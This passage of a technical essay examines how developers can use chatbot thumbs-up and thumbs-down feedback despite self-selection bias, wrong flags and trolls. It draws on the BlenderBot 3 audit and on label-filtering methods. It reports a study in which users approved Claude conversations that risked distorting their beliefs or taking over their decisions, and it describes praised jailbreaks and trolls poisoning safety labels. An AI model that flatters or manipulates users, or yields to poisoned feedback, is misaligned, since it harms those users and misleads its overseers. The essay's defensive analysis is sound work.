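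The planning version led to better briefs. An AI judge scored them 0.089 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4, a small difference of about 0.3 standard deviations. Human raters scored 117 of the 594 briefs. Ten were used to calibrate the AI judge, and on the other 107 the difference in human scores was larger, at 0.44 points. The participants who had planned also wrote slightly better second briefs, without the planning tool. Yet they rated the assistant less helpful, at 4.40 out of 5 compared with 4.77 from the other participants. They spent an average of 28 minutes on the first brief, while the others spent 16, and found the work more demanding.

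Kewenig and colleagues asked participants about helpfulness once, right after the first brief. Participants then knew how much effort they had put in, but not how their brief compared with other people's. A developer who relied on these ratings would remove a feature that improved people's work, and a troll filter wouldn't prevent this because the users were sincere. A thumbs button might not have shown the difference in ratings, since both averages were well above the middle of the scale.

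The experiment gives a reason to ask again once the user has seen the result, although it didn't test whether a later rating would have been more accurate. For code, that might be after it has run, while an immediate reaction is probably enough for a joke. Asking later loses many answers. About half of the participants didn't complete a survey three days afterwards, even though it gave them a chance to win extra money. Waiting also doesn't help if the user never finds out how well the work turned out.

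### Whom to ask

Ratings can also mislead because the people who volunteer them are unusual, a problem called self-selection. Suppose q is the share of responses that satisfy users, a is the chance that a satisfied user clicks thumbs-up, and b is the chance that a dissatisfied user clicks thumbs-down. Among the clicks, the expected share of thumbs-up is

q·a / (q·a + (1 − q)·b)

The share of clicks that are thumbs-down matches the share of responses that are unsatisfactory only if satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to click. If 80% of responses are satisfactory but dissatisfied users are four times as likely to click as satisfied ones, half of the clicks will be thumbs-down.

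*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) groups conversations by topic and models how often people click in each group to correct for this bias. In simulated feedback, the plain average was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. The best method reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but it relied on prior assumptions about how often people click when satisfied and when dissatisfied. Without those assumptions, similar methods were wrong by 22 to 33 points.

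Different situations can produce the same clicks. Suppose 10,000 responses receive 200 thumbs-up and 200 thumbs-down. Half the responses might have been good, with 4% of both satisfied and dissatisfied users clicking. Or 80% might have been good, with 2.5% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users clicking. More clicks of the same kind wouldn't help the developer distinguish between these situations.

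Asking users about a random sample of responses would let the developer estimate q, the share of responses that are good. Morandi and Viswanathan don't test this, but it follows from their model, because the user's satisfaction no longer determines which responses the developer hears about. If 1,000 users reply and 800 are satisfied, q is about 80%, give or take 2.5 points. In the example, that means about 8,000 responses were good and 2,000 were bad. Each group received 200 correct votes, so users gave a thumbs-up to 2.5% of the good responses (a) and a thumbs-down to 10% of the bad ones (b). The developer can correct for this difference by giving each volunteered thumbs-up four times the weight of a thumbs-down, ideally with separate weights for each topic.

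Asking users for feedback works well only if most of them answer. If 90% reply and 80% of the replies are positive, the true share of satisfied users is between 72% and 82%. If only 40% reply, with the same share of positive replies, it is between 32% and 92%. The request should therefore be quick to answer, and the developer should record who ignored it.

Random requests for feedback also make it harder for trolls to choose their targets. A troll who wants to flag every answer about a certain politician has to wait to be asked about one. Limiting each account to one request a month would stop heavy users from dominating the sample, but the results would then describe the average user's experience rather than the average response. An attacker with many accounts would still receive more requests, and anyone who receives one can lie or make a mistake, so the developer also needs trusted reviewers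 to judge some of the same responses.

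## Measuring how reliable the flags are

To find out how often flags are right, a developer can have trusted people judge a sample of messages and compare their verdicts with the users' clicks. This trusted set has to include messages nobody clicked on, so the developer can also see how many bad messages users didn't flag. Reviewers shouldn't see the clicks before they decide, since that could sway them.

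Xu and colleagues published an audit of this kind for BlenderBot 3. It covers 227,637 conversations from 5 August to 17 November 2022, including about 2.7 million bot messages. Users flagged about 2% of those messages and liked a similar share. Feedback came from 31% of users and appeared in 19% of conversations.

### The BlenderBot 3 audit

The researchers sampled each kind of feedback separately, for a total of nearly 16,000 bot messages. A purely random sample of that size would have contained only about 320 flags, about 13 of them for inappropriate messages. Three crowdworkers judged each sampled message good or bad, and the majority verdict counted.

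| User's click | Bot messages | Messages audited | Judged good |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,637,942 | 6,207 | 82.5% |
| Liked | 51,338 | 2,965 | 89.7% |
| Flagged: inappropriate | 2,272 | 2,272 | 45.8% |
| Flagged: off topic | 21,584 | 1,495 | 38.4% |
| Flagged: nonsensical | 26,747 | 1,515 | 53.2% |
| Flagged: other | 5,195 | 1,390 | 70.5% |

Flagged messages were worse than unrated ones whatever reason the user gave, but the crowdworkers still considered many of the flagged messages good. They agreed with users most often about messages flagged as off-topic and least often about those flagged as "other".

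### What a flag is worth

The four percentages for flagged messages can't simply be averaged, because some reasons were much more common than others. Multiplying each percentage by the number of messages it applies to gives the estimated number of good messages that users flagged:

0.458 × 2,272 + 0.384 × 21,584 + 0.532 × 26,747 + 0.705 × 5,195 ≈ 27,200

Users flagged 55,798 messages, of which about 49% were good and 51% were bad. A developer who treated every flagged message as bad would mislabel almost half of them.

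Flags are informative even though only about half of the flagged messages were bad, because most of the bot's messages were good. Among unrated messages, 17.5% were bad, so the odds of a message being bad were 17.5 to 82.5, or 0.21. Among flagged messages, the odds were 51.2 to 48.8, or 1.05. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a message is bad by about five. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence, multiplying the odds that a message is good by a little less than two.

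Users flagged only about 6% of the bad messages, or about 28,600 out of 495,500. Of the rest, about 461,600 were unrated (17.5% of the 2,637,942 unrated messages) and about 5,300 were liked (10.3% of the 51,338 liked messages).

Users also flagged about 1.2% of the good messages. Because good messages outnumbered bad ones by more than four to one, even this low rate made half of the flags wrong. The share of wrong flags grows as a chatbot improves. If only 5% of its messages were bad, and users kept flagging 6% of the bad ones and 1.2% of the good ones, four out of five flags would be wrong. The share of correct flags can therefore fall even if no trolls have arrived.

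### Crowdworkers as the standard of truth

These calculations assume that the audited messages were typical of their groups and that the crowdworkers' majority verdict was correct. The first assumption matters less, because sampling error in the 49% figure is only about 1.6 percentage points either way, and small differences between the message counts in Xu and colleagues' tables hardly change the result.

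The second assumption matters more. Suppose the majority verdict was wrong 10% of the time, at random. The crowdworkers would then have labelled many good messages bad, and the true share of unrated messages that were bad would be about 9% rather than 17.5%. A flag would multiply the odds that a message was bad by about ten, and flags would have caught about 10% of the bad messages. About 49% of flagged messages would still be good, because good and bad messages are about equally common among them, so errors in the two directions nearly cancel. The error rate can't have been much higher than 10% if it was the same for all messages, since the crowdworkers judged only 10.3% of the liked messages bad.

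Errors that depend on the message could also distort the audit's results. A user who knew when a bridge opened might flag a wrong date as "nonsensical or incorrect", and three crowdworkers who didn't look it up might call the answer good. The audit would then count a correct flag as a false one. If both the user and the crowdworkers believed a fluent but false answer, the audit would miss the error.

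Outsiders also find it hard to judge what a user wanted. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) examined ratings of conversations with recommendation chatbots. For user satisfaction, a single outside rater had a reliability of 0.30, where 1 means no random disagreement. Combining several raters increased this to 0.69. By the standard formula for averaging ratings, three raters would reach about 0.56. Judging whether one message makes sense is probably easier than judging satisfaction, but a developer who can afford it should use more than three reviewers for difficult cases, and experts for factual ones.

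### Flags from hostile conversations

Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if BlenderBot 3's safety classifier marked more than 5% of its messages as unsafe, and standard otherwise. The following comparison combines their flag rates with the audit, weighting the reasons as before.

| | Standard | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Bot messages that users flagged | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Unrated messages judged good | 84.8% | 76.6% |
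| Flagged messages judged good | 50% | 45% |
| Liked messages judged good | 91.7% | 80.9% |
| Bad messages that users flagged | 8% | 4% |
| Factor by which a flag raises the odds of "bad" | 5.7 | 4.0 |
| Factor by which a like raises the odds of "good" | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Flags from adversarial conversations were correct slightly more often than flags from standard ones, partly because the bot made more mistakes in adversarial conversations, so users had more bad messages to flag. After adjusting for this, a flag in an adversarial conversation was somewhat weaker evidence than one in a standard conversation, but it still multiplied the odds that a message was bad by four. If most users in adversarial conversations had been reversing their ratings, flagged messages would have been better than unrated ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that much of the feedback in these conversations may be genuine.

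Discarding all feedback from adversarial conversations would remove about a fifth of the flags without making the rest more accurate. It would also remove feedback on the bot's worst behavior. The crowdworkers judged 2.4% of the bot's messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 0.6% in standard ones, so about three-fifths of its inappropriate messages came from the adversarial group. Users often provoked these messages, but a developer still needs to know about them.

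The case for giving less weight to likes from adversarial conversations is better, because those likes were only slightly better than no click. That difference is uncertain, because the audit included only a few hundred such likes. Flags for inappropriate messages were also less accurate in these conversations, where crowdworkers judged 50% of the flagged messages good, compared with 44% in standard conversations.

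The split doesn't cleanly separate trolls from other users. It relies on the old safety classifier, which performed poorly on these conversations, and it puts polite trolls in the standard group. An average can also hide a minority of users who reverse every rating. The comparison is evidence against excluding people for being rude, but a developer still has to check individual users' ratings.

### How to read silence

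Users gave no feedback on about 96% of BlenderBot 3's messages. Of these unrated messages, 82.5% were good, compared with an estimated 82.0% of all messages, so a developer can infer almost nothing about a message's quality from a lack of feedback. If a developer labelled all the unrated messages good, about 461,600 of the labels would be wrong, which is 16 times the number of bad messages that users flagged. If the developer labelled them all bad instead, more than four in five of the labels would be wrong.

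A missing flag can be more informative when it comes from a user who often flags bad messages. Suppose 18% of messages are bad and a certain user flags half of the bad ones and none of the good ones. If this user doesn't flag a message, the chance that it is bad falls from 18% to about 10%. For a user who never flags anything, it stays at 18%. Xu and colleagues didn't measure this effect, but a developer who stores user identifiers could check for it with an audit.

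Most users give no feedback, and ignoring them gives a misleading picture of the chatbot as a whole. Only 48% of the clicks on BlenderBot 3's messages were thumbs-up, although the crowdworkers' verdicts suggest that 82% of its messages were good. Morandi and Viswanathan cite a similar gap in a commercial deployment, where 34% of the feedback was positive but an estimated 83% of the responses were good. That estimate came from a statistical correction, so it is weaker evidence than an audit.

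Such a correction can also fail even when its model predicts the clicks well. In Morandi and Viswanathan's main simulation, one model assumed that, within a topic, satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to click. Its estimate of the share of good responses was off by 26 percentage points. Their best model's estimate was off by 8 points, but it predicted the number of clicks only slightly better.

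A developer can detect this error by comparing the estimate with a small set of responses that people have judged. This is especially important when there are trolls, because the simulations assume that everybody who clicks tells the truth. In the BlenderBot 3 data, the crowdworkers disagreed with about 30% of the clicks.

A regular audit should therefore include both flagged and unrated messages. For BlenderBot 3, 1,000 flagged messages would contain about 510 bad ones, compared with about 175 in 1,000 unrated messages. Checking flagged messages finds failures faster, but only the kinds that users notice and report.

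### Feedback in follow-up messages

Users who ignore the buttons may still say what they think in their next message. In Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, one of the researchers read 300 conversations from LMSYS, a public collection of chats with many models. Of the 223 left after offensive and non-English conversations were removed, 77 contained feedback. Only nine of the 101 pieces of feedback were positive, which is to be expected, since a complaint is more likely than praise to get the user a better answer.

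The researchers sorted the feedback into five categories: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing out an error and correcting it, asking for something missing, and praise. They then used a language model to find and classify such passages. It picked out 134, of which 58 were correct.

Liu and colleagues applied the same categories to LMSYS and to WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to GPT models in exchange for sharing their logs. They labelled every user message after the first in about 100 conversations, and found that feedback made up more than half of the messages late in long conversations. Then they gave GPT-4o-mini new instructions with worked examples. On these conversations, 61% of the messages it flagged as feedback were feedback, and it found 36% of all the feedback.

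The automatic detector was worse at recognising praise. When it had to separate praise from complaints, only about a quarter of the messages it labelled as praise were correct. Liu and colleagues used automatic detection to collect praised requests, which weakens their finding that these requests were slightly more toxic than average. The difference they measured could be too large or too small.

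To test whether complaints were useful for training, researchers had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to requests that had drawn a complaint. They included the complaint in the prompt for one version of the answers and gave only the original request for the other. They then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on answers from each collection, which gave four comparisons.

Models trained on answers written with the user's complaint in view scored higher than models trained on answers written without it in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a test of 80 short questions with a follow-up each. For Vicuna trained on WildChat, the score rose from 6.38 to 6.86 out of 10. On WildBench, which uses longer and more complex requests from real users, including the complaint lowered scores in all four comparisons. The same Vicuna model scored 28.0 without the complaint and 23.4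 with it, compared with 26.0 before this training. Training on new answers to randomly chosen requests also did at least as well on WildBench as training on new answers to the requests that had drawn complaints.

Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints teaches a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which helps with vague questions but gets in the way when the instructions are clear. This seems plausible, because if somebody asks for a graph and then wants the y-axis labelled, a model may learn to add labels that the next user didn't ask for.

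Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation is partly to blame. They had models revise answers that users had complained about, with and without access to the complaint. Gemini 3 Flash fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. For Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. Yet a stronger Gemini model judging the two revisions tended to prefer the one written without the complaint. Even when only the revision written with the complaint had fixed the problem, the judge chose it 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3-8B.

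The judge's mistakes are hard to count exactly on real conversations, because the researchers used the same model to decide whether a problem had been fixed. A human reviewer's agreement with those decisions was 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.81 in another test, in which the researchers inserted errors into good answers. In that more reliable test, the judge chose the corrected answer 55% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 81% for Qwen3-8B. The researchers didn't train any models on the revised answers, so it's unclear how much of Liu and colleagues' result the judge's mistakes explain.

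Developers who replace crowdworkers with a language model to audit flags risk losing correct ones, because the model may reject a flag when it can't detect the error the user saw. Those flags are some of the most useful, since they contain information the model lacks.

The inserted errors also show how much a bare thumbs-down can help. Telling the models only that something was wrong raised the share of errors they fixed by 3 percentage points for Gemini 3 Flash and 10 points for Qwen3-8B. A full explanation raised it by 9 and 32 points, respectively. The complaint was always true in these tests, so they don't show how a model would respond to a troll.

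Some correct complaints shouldn't change the model for everyone. One user asked for a pasta recipe and later said it should be vegan, which doesn't make the original recipe bad. A language model judged that only 48% of the complaints from real conversations would apply to everybody who asked the same question, and a human reviewer agreed with 86% of a sample of its decisions. Reviewers auditing flags could make a similar judgment to separate false flags from personal preferences.

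### Sincere approval of harmful answers

Liu and colleagues reproduce a real conversation in which a user praised a model for an answer that broke its safety rules. In the praised jailbreaks from LMSYS, users seemed to encourage the model to do harmful tasks, which makes the praise part of the attack even if the user also liked the answer. Reviewers in an audit therefore have to judge the answer itself, not whether the user was satisfied.

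Users can also approve of conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used a language model to look for signs that Claude might be distorting the user's beliefs, making moral judgements on the user's behalf, or taking over personal decisions, for example by writing every message in a romantic relationship. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of these had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

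The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had already happened. The share of thumbs-up was still above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they seemed to have acted against their own values or accepted judgements that weren't theirs. Users expressed regret in many of the conversations in this second group. They apparently gave lower ratings when they had noticed the harm, but someone who now believes a conspiracy theory has no reason to flag the conversation that confirmed it.

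In the study, people did not independently judge each rating. The language model sometimes misclassified conversations, and it assessed them as a whole, so a user may have liked one harmless answer in a troubling exchange. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful response. Still, an audit like BlenderBot 3's could easily miss this problem, because a message may look kind and sensible to three strangers when the harm comes from the many messages around it. Reviewers of personal conversations need to see much more of the exchange, which makes the audit slower and more intrusive.

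## Filtering suspect feedback by example and by user

Reviewers can audit a few thousand clicks, but a popular chatbot may collect millions. To check the rest, a developer can train a model on the users' labels and look for labels that don't fit the pattern. Ju and colleagues tested several filters of this kind on their SafetyMix benchmark, and the same methods could work for thumbs-down feedback.

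### Checking each label against a model

A model's predictions are a poor check on the labels in its own training data, because it may have memorised them, mistakes included. Ju and colleagues therefore use k-fold cross-validation. They split the data into k folds, train a model on all but one, and use it to predict the labels in the remaining fold. They repeat this until every label has a prediction from a model that wasn't trained on it. The recipe they released with their code uses three folds. A label is disputed if the prediction contradicts it.

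With thumbs data, it seems safer to put all of one user's labels in the same fold. Otherwise, the model that checks a troll's label has already learned from the troll's other labels.

The developer can then remove the disputed labels or flip them, so that "safe" becomes "unsafe" and vice versa. Flipping keeps more data, but it turns a correct label into a false one whenever the model is wrong. Suppose half of the labels come from helpers, who are always right, and half from trolls, who are wrong 80% of the time, so 40% of the labels are false. A model trained on these labels is right 70% of the time on both groups' examples. If the developer flips every disputed label, the new labels are the model's predictions, and 30% of them are false. If the developer removes the disputed labels instead, 54% of the labels remain, and 22% of those are false.

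Soft bootstrapping is a gentler option that Ju and colleagues also tried. It trains the model toward a blend of the user's label and the model's own current prediction:

target = b · (user's label) + (1 − b) · (model's prediction)

Suppose a user marks a message unsafe, but the model gives it a 20% chance of being unsafe. If b, the weight on the user's label, is 0.8, the training target is 84% rather than 100%. A false label still pulls the model in the wrong direction, but less strongly.

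### Using the rest of a user's labels

These methods judge each label separately, without considering the user's other labels. In the example above, the model would dispute 30% of a helper's labels and 62% of a troll's, so a single dispute is weak evidence that the user is a troll. Ten labels from the same user provide much stronger evidence. Removing every user with at least five disputed labels out of ten would remove 87% of the trolls and 15% of the helpers. About half of the data would remain, much as when filtering individual labels, but only about 10% of it would be false instead of 22%. This calculation makes the optimistic assumption that a user's ten disputes are independent.

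Ju and colleagues tested a filter like this, which removes all of a user's labels if the share of disputed ones exceeds a threshold. They also tested a two-step version that first removes suspect users, then the disputed labels of the remaining users. The second step helps with trolls who stay just under the threshold and with honest mistakes.

Another version gives each label a score that combines the two kinds of evidence:

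score = a · f(x) + (1 − a) · g(user's other examples)

Here f(x) measures how strongly the model disputes the label on example x, and g summarises the same measure over the user's other examples, for instance by averaging it. The developer removes labels with high scores. When a is 1, the score ignores the user's other examples, and when a is 0, it depends on them alone. (The text of the paper describes these settings the other way round, which contradicts its formula.)

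Suppose a and the threshold are both 0.5, and a label has an f of 0.6. If the user's other labels average 0.2, the label scores 0.4 and is kept. If they average 0.7, it scores 0.65 and is removed. The combined score can also save some of a part-time troll's correct labels. If the user's other labels average 0.7, a label with an f of 0.1 would still score 0.4 and be kept, whereas a filter that removed whole users would discard it.

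### Results on SafetyMix

The error rates below come from the set-up described earlier, with 200 labelled messages, about ten from each user, and as many trolls as helpers. The ordinary trolls were part-time ones who mislabelled 80% of their messages. Trolls had also labelled the validation set, the separate data that researchers use to decide when to stop training. The released recipe therefore cleans the training set first, uses a model trained on the result to clean the validation set, and then trains the final classifier.

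| Trolls in the data | Filter | Classifier error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 31% |
| Ordinary | Remove disputed examples | 19% |
| Ordinary | Remove suspect users, then disputed examples | 12% |
| Ordinary | Perfect knowledge | 8% |
| Gaslight | None | 21% |
| Gaslight | User-based filters | 28–38% |

Against ordinary trolls, removing disputed examples achieved about half the improvement possible with perfect knowledge, and the two-step filter achieved about four-fifths. Even with perfect knowledge, the error was 8%, compared with 4% when all 200 messages came from helpers, presumably because the classifier had fewer good labels to learn from. User-based methods worked best in most of the settings Ju and colleagues tried.

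Gaslight trolls, who supply only subtly unsafe text and always mark it safe, were the clear exception. Against them, user-based filters made the classifier worse than no filter. This is probably because veiled abuse has few of the obvious signs, such as swear words, that a classifier learns from helpers. A model trained on both groups' labels therefore tends to predict that such text is safe, which matches the trolls' labels. The trolls' labels also push the model toward calling abuse safe in general, so its predictions start to conflict with the labels of helpers who correctly mark ordinary abuse unsafe. The filter then removes helpers and keeps trolls, and the final classifier learns from a larger share of false labels than it would without the filter.

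Running the filter again wouldn't fix this, because nobody in the data labels veiled abuse correctly. The developer would need to add a trusted set that includes examples of veiled abuse. A similar attack on a chatbot that collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might come from users who rate only fluent but false answers, and always give them a thumbs-up. A trusted set of easy cases wouldn't expose these users.

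The benchmark also differs from a real product in ways that affect the results. Half of its users are trolls, probably far more than in most products, which makes filtering look more valuable. Each user supplies about ten labels, which makes trolls easier to identify. Each experiment includes only one type of troll, so a developer can't tell from the results how well one filter would handle a mixture.

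Ju and colleagues then tried the methods on 527 messages from 81 real conversations with BlenderBot 3 and got similar results. Messages were easier to judge alongside others from the same person. That fits the larger BlenderBot 3 dataset, in which Xu and colleagues report that crowdworkers judged 23% of users' messages inappropriate in adversarial conversations and 4.8% in standard ones. Some of that gap exists because they used a safety classifier to define the two groups. Ju and colleagues' test on real conversations is only weak evidence that the filters would work on thumbs-down clicks. It was small, and abuse is often visible in typed messages, whereas a false thumbs-down looks exactly like an honest one.

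### Users who rarely click

The advantage of user-based filters depends on having several labels from each user. Suppose 5% of users are trolls, and the model disputes 70% of a troll's labels and 30% of a helper's. Each dispute then multiplies the odds that a user is a troll by 0.7/0.3, or 7/3, and each agreement divides them by the same number:

odds of a troll = (0.05 / 0.95) · (7/3)^(disputes − agreements)

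For a user with seven disputes in ten labels, the exponent is 4 and the odds of being a troll are about 1.56, or a 61% chance. A user with two disputes in two labels has only a 22% chance of being a troll, even though every label is disputed. A user with 14 disputes in 20 labels, the same proportion as seven in ten, has a 98% chance.

A rule based only on the percentage of disputed labels would therefore be most likely to wrongly remove helpers who rarely click. If every user gave one label and the developer removed everyone whose label the model disputed, the filter would remove 30% of the helpers, and about nine in ten of the removed users would be helpers. If every user gave ten labels and the developer removed those with at least seven disputed labels, the filter would remove 65% of the trolls and only 1% of the helpers, and about three-quarters of the removed users would be trolls.

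To be 95% sure that a user is a troll, the developer would need seven more disputes than agreements. A troll would reach that point after 17 or 18 labels on average, or about 35 conversations at one label every two conversations. Many trolls would have lost interest by then.

One solution is to start every user from the average and let the evidence move them away from it gradually. In this example, the model disputes 32% of all labels. The developer can pretend that each user arrives with ten earlier labels, 3.2 of them disputed, and calculate

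smoothed dispute rate = (disputes + 3.2) / (labels + 10)

A user with two disputes in two labels gets a rate of 43%, a user with seven in ten gets 51%, and a user with 70 in 100 gets 67%. A threshold of 50% would keep the first user and remove the other two. The number of pretend labels, ten, is arbitrary, and a developer could tune it using an audit.

More accurate checking also reduces the number of labels needed. At the rates assumed earlier for a trusted reviewer (80% disagreement with trolls and 20% with helpers), each disagreement multiplies the odds that a user is a troll by four instead of 7/3. A developer could use the model to pick out suspicious users and ask reviewers to check a few labels from each before removing anybody.

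### Weighting instead of removing

A user with a 22% chance of being a troll is still probably a helper, so removing them wastes good labels. But keeping their labels at full weight gives a possible troll the same influence as a proven helper. Giving the labels less weight keeps them in use while limiting that influence.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, describe a method that learns each annotator's reliability while it trains the chatbot. It starts by assuming that each annotator is right with some probability η. It then calculates the chance that a particular label is correct:

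w = p·η / (p·η + (1 − p)·(1 − η))

p is the probability that the current model assigns to the label being right, before considering who gave it. Training uses the label with weight w and the opposite label with weight 1 − w. The method then sets η to the average w over all of that annotator's labels, and the cycle repeats. This is a form of expectation–maximization, which alternates between estimating something hidden (here, which labels are correct) and fitting a model to the estimates. In practice, Cao and colleagues update η a little after each small batch of data.

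If the model gives a label only a 30% chance of being right, w is 79% when the user's reliability is 0.9, 30% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 0.2. A disputed label therefore still counts if the user has a good record, but is mostly evidence for the opposite label if the user has a bad one.

Cao and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref, a dataset of preference pairs from 227 human annotators, by comparing DPO with and without the weights. They had an automatic judge compare the models' answers with a fixed set of reference answers, and they adjusted for length. With the weights, Llama-3-8B's win rate was 41.1%, up from 36.7% without them, and Mistral-7B's was 31.8%, up from 28.8%.

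It is hard to tell how much of this came from knowing who gave each label. On another dataset, which had no annotator identifiers, Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as one annotator's, and Mistral-7B's win rate still rose from 28.5% to 35.5%. That gain can only have come from doubting individual labels. The 35.5% win rate also depended on starting η at 0.9; it was about 31% when η started at 0.99 or 0.55.

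The method also relies on the model being roughly right to begin with. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned model could assign high confidence to false labels. The method would then lower its reliability estimates for the users who were trying to correct the model. They didn't see this happen, but they started from models that were already well trained.

Another approach is to limit how much any one user can affect the result. *Good Learners for Evil Teachers* (Dekel and Shamir, 2009) does this for a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier in which researchers can measure how much each training example contributes. When most labels are good, a malicious user's examples tend to contribute unusually much, because the classifier keeps disagreeing with their labels. The method therefore stops each user's average contribution from exceeding the overall average by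 more than a set margin. The margin is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels from that user, so someone with four labels gets five times as much leeway as someone with 100. This is sensible because the averages of people who rarely click vary more by chance.

Dekel and Shamir tested the method on six tasks that involved sorting news articles by subject. They divided the articles among 100 simulated users and made between 5 and 40 of them malicious by reversing all their labels. With 40 malicious users, the method reduced the extra error they caused to about a fifth of what it was with ordinary training on three of the tasks. But the articles were assigned to users at random, whereas chatbot users choose their own subjects. Dekel and Shamir also tested a related method with each user labelling a single subject. It usually helped when few labels were false, but its advantage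 disappeared once more than about 35% were false.

A user who is reliably wrong could get a negative weight, which reverses their labels. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* multiplies the difference between two reward scores by a learned trust value for each rater, which can be positive or negative. In simulations with ten raters, the method learned the right reward in about 99% of cases when reliable raters outnumbered adversarial ones. With one reliable rater and three adversarial ones, it learned the reverse of the right reward every time. Raters who lied a quarter or half of the time got trust values near or slightly above zero, so the method mostly ignored their labels instead of reversing them.

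For thumbs, it would be safer not to allow negative weights. A troll who worked out that the developer was reversing their clicks could start rating honestly, and the developer would then turn correct labels into false ones. Setting the minimum weight at zero gives up some information but prevents this.

### Honest users whom a filter may silence

A filter that looks for disagreement will also flag honest people with unusual opinions. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens, using two datasets in which the original researchers had identified spammers through checks such as attention tests. In one, 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, and 19 of them were spammers. In the other, 207 crowdworkers answered 16 questions about their work, and 40 of them were spammers. Fleisig and colleagues scored each person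 with three common measures of reliability and removed those with the lowest scores.

The filters often removed people who disagreed instead of spammers. On the safety ratings, two of the three measures identified spammers best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of people, although about 15% were spammers. On the crowdworker survey, no filter classified people more accurately than assuming that nobody was a spammer. When the filters removed more than about 5% of people, the average answers moved further from those of the genuine participants. The spammer labels may contain errors, and both datasets are about opinions, so the results may not hold for factual questions. Still, these results are a good reason to start with a filter that removes very few users.

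Most of the spammers in these datasets looked statistically like everybody else, and those who stood out tended to give the same answer every time. Measures based on agreement are bad at catching such people, because someone who always picks the most common answer will often agree with the crowd. This is a serious problem for thumbs feedback because, according to the BlenderBot 3 audit, a user who liked everything would have been right about 82% of the time, while about half of all flags were wrong. A filter that counted all disagreements equally would therefore tend to keep people who like everything and remove people who report faults. The developer can reduce this bias by comparing each user's flags with other users' flags, and their likes with other users' likes.

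Some disagreements are more suspicious than others. *CleanRM* (2026) argues that noise varies between examples. People will mostly agree that a response is bad if it breaks an explicit instruction, but they may reasonably differ over whether a practical answer is better than a sympathetic one. More ratings won't always settle such cases, and *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research in which they didn't settle disagreement over whether one sentence follows from another. When deciding whether somebody is a troll, a developer could therefore count disputes about clear errors, such as the wrong date for a bridge, and ignore disputes about tone.

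Clear errors cause a different problem, because the user may be right where the model is wrong. Suppose an engineer flags ten answers about bridges, and the model marks seven of the flags as wrong because it has learned the same false dates as the chatbot. The earlier calculation gives the engineer a 61% chance of being a troll, but removing the engineer would lose some of the most useful flags. The calculation is wrong because it treats the seven disagreements as independent evidence, when they all come from one gap in the model's knowledge.

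A human check can usually correct this. As before, assume that reviewers disagree with 20% of helpers' flags and 80% of trolls' flags. If a trusted reviewer looks up the facts for five more of the engineer's flags and agrees with four, the chance that the engineer is a troll falls from 61% to about 2%.

The model may also be less accurate for some groups of users. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested how often 17 reward models picked the better of two responses, before and after a rule-based program translated the prompts and responses into African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. All 17 models were less accurate on the translated text, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12.

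A threshold can magnify a four-point difference. If a model disputed 34% of one group's honest labels instead of 30%, the share of that group's honest users with at least seven disputes in ten labels would double, from 1.1% to 2.2%. This is only an illustration, because Mire and colleagues tested pairs of translated texts, not thumbs ratings. Subtracting a fixed amount from the group's dispute rate probably wouldn't solve the problem, because *The Dialect Tax* (2026) found that every reward model it tested favoured mainstream American English on some topics and African American English on others.

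Some methods are designed to distinguish groups that disagree from individuals who answer carelessly. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) presents a method that estimates a separate correct answer for each group of annotators, then uses that group's answer to assess each member's reliability. In simulations with a majority of 80% and a minority of 20%, its reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a standard method that assumes one correct answer for everybody. On real data, the method helped train models to predict how different groups would rate politeness, but it made no significant difference for offensiveness.

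This method would be hard to use on thumbs. In the simulations, five labels per item were enough to estimate a minority's answers with 92% accuracy when the minority made up 30% of annotators, but 15 labels weren't enough to reach that accuracy when it made up 10%. Most chatbot responses get no label, and a response in a private conversation can get at most one, from its user. The method also requires the developer to know or guess which group each user belongs to. Collecting that information would intrude on users' privacy, and *Beyond Consensus* (2026) warns that treating people as members of demographic groups can hide differences within each group.

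A developer who can't identify groups can still check whom the filter removes. For example, reviewers can judge a random sample of removed users' labels mixed with labels from users who stayed, without being told which are which. If reviewers agree with 60% of the removed users' flags about medicine but only 10% of their flags about politics, the filter is probably discarding useful medical feedback, and the developer can raise the threshold for that subject. The reviewers should include people who know the subject and the relevant variety of English, since reviewers who share the model's blind spots would approve its mistakes.

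## Handling coordinated trolls and many accounts

Cross-validation filters treat disagreement with the crowd as a warning sign, so they fail when most of the crowd is lying. Suppose nine in ten users are trolls who reverse 95% of their labels, and the helpers make mistakes 5% of the time. Then 86% of the labels are false, and a model trained on them learns that good responses are bad. If it learned this rule perfectly, its predictions would contradict 95% of a helper's labels and only 5% of a troll's, and the filter would remove the helpers. Using more folds wouldn't help, because every fold contains the same mixture of users.

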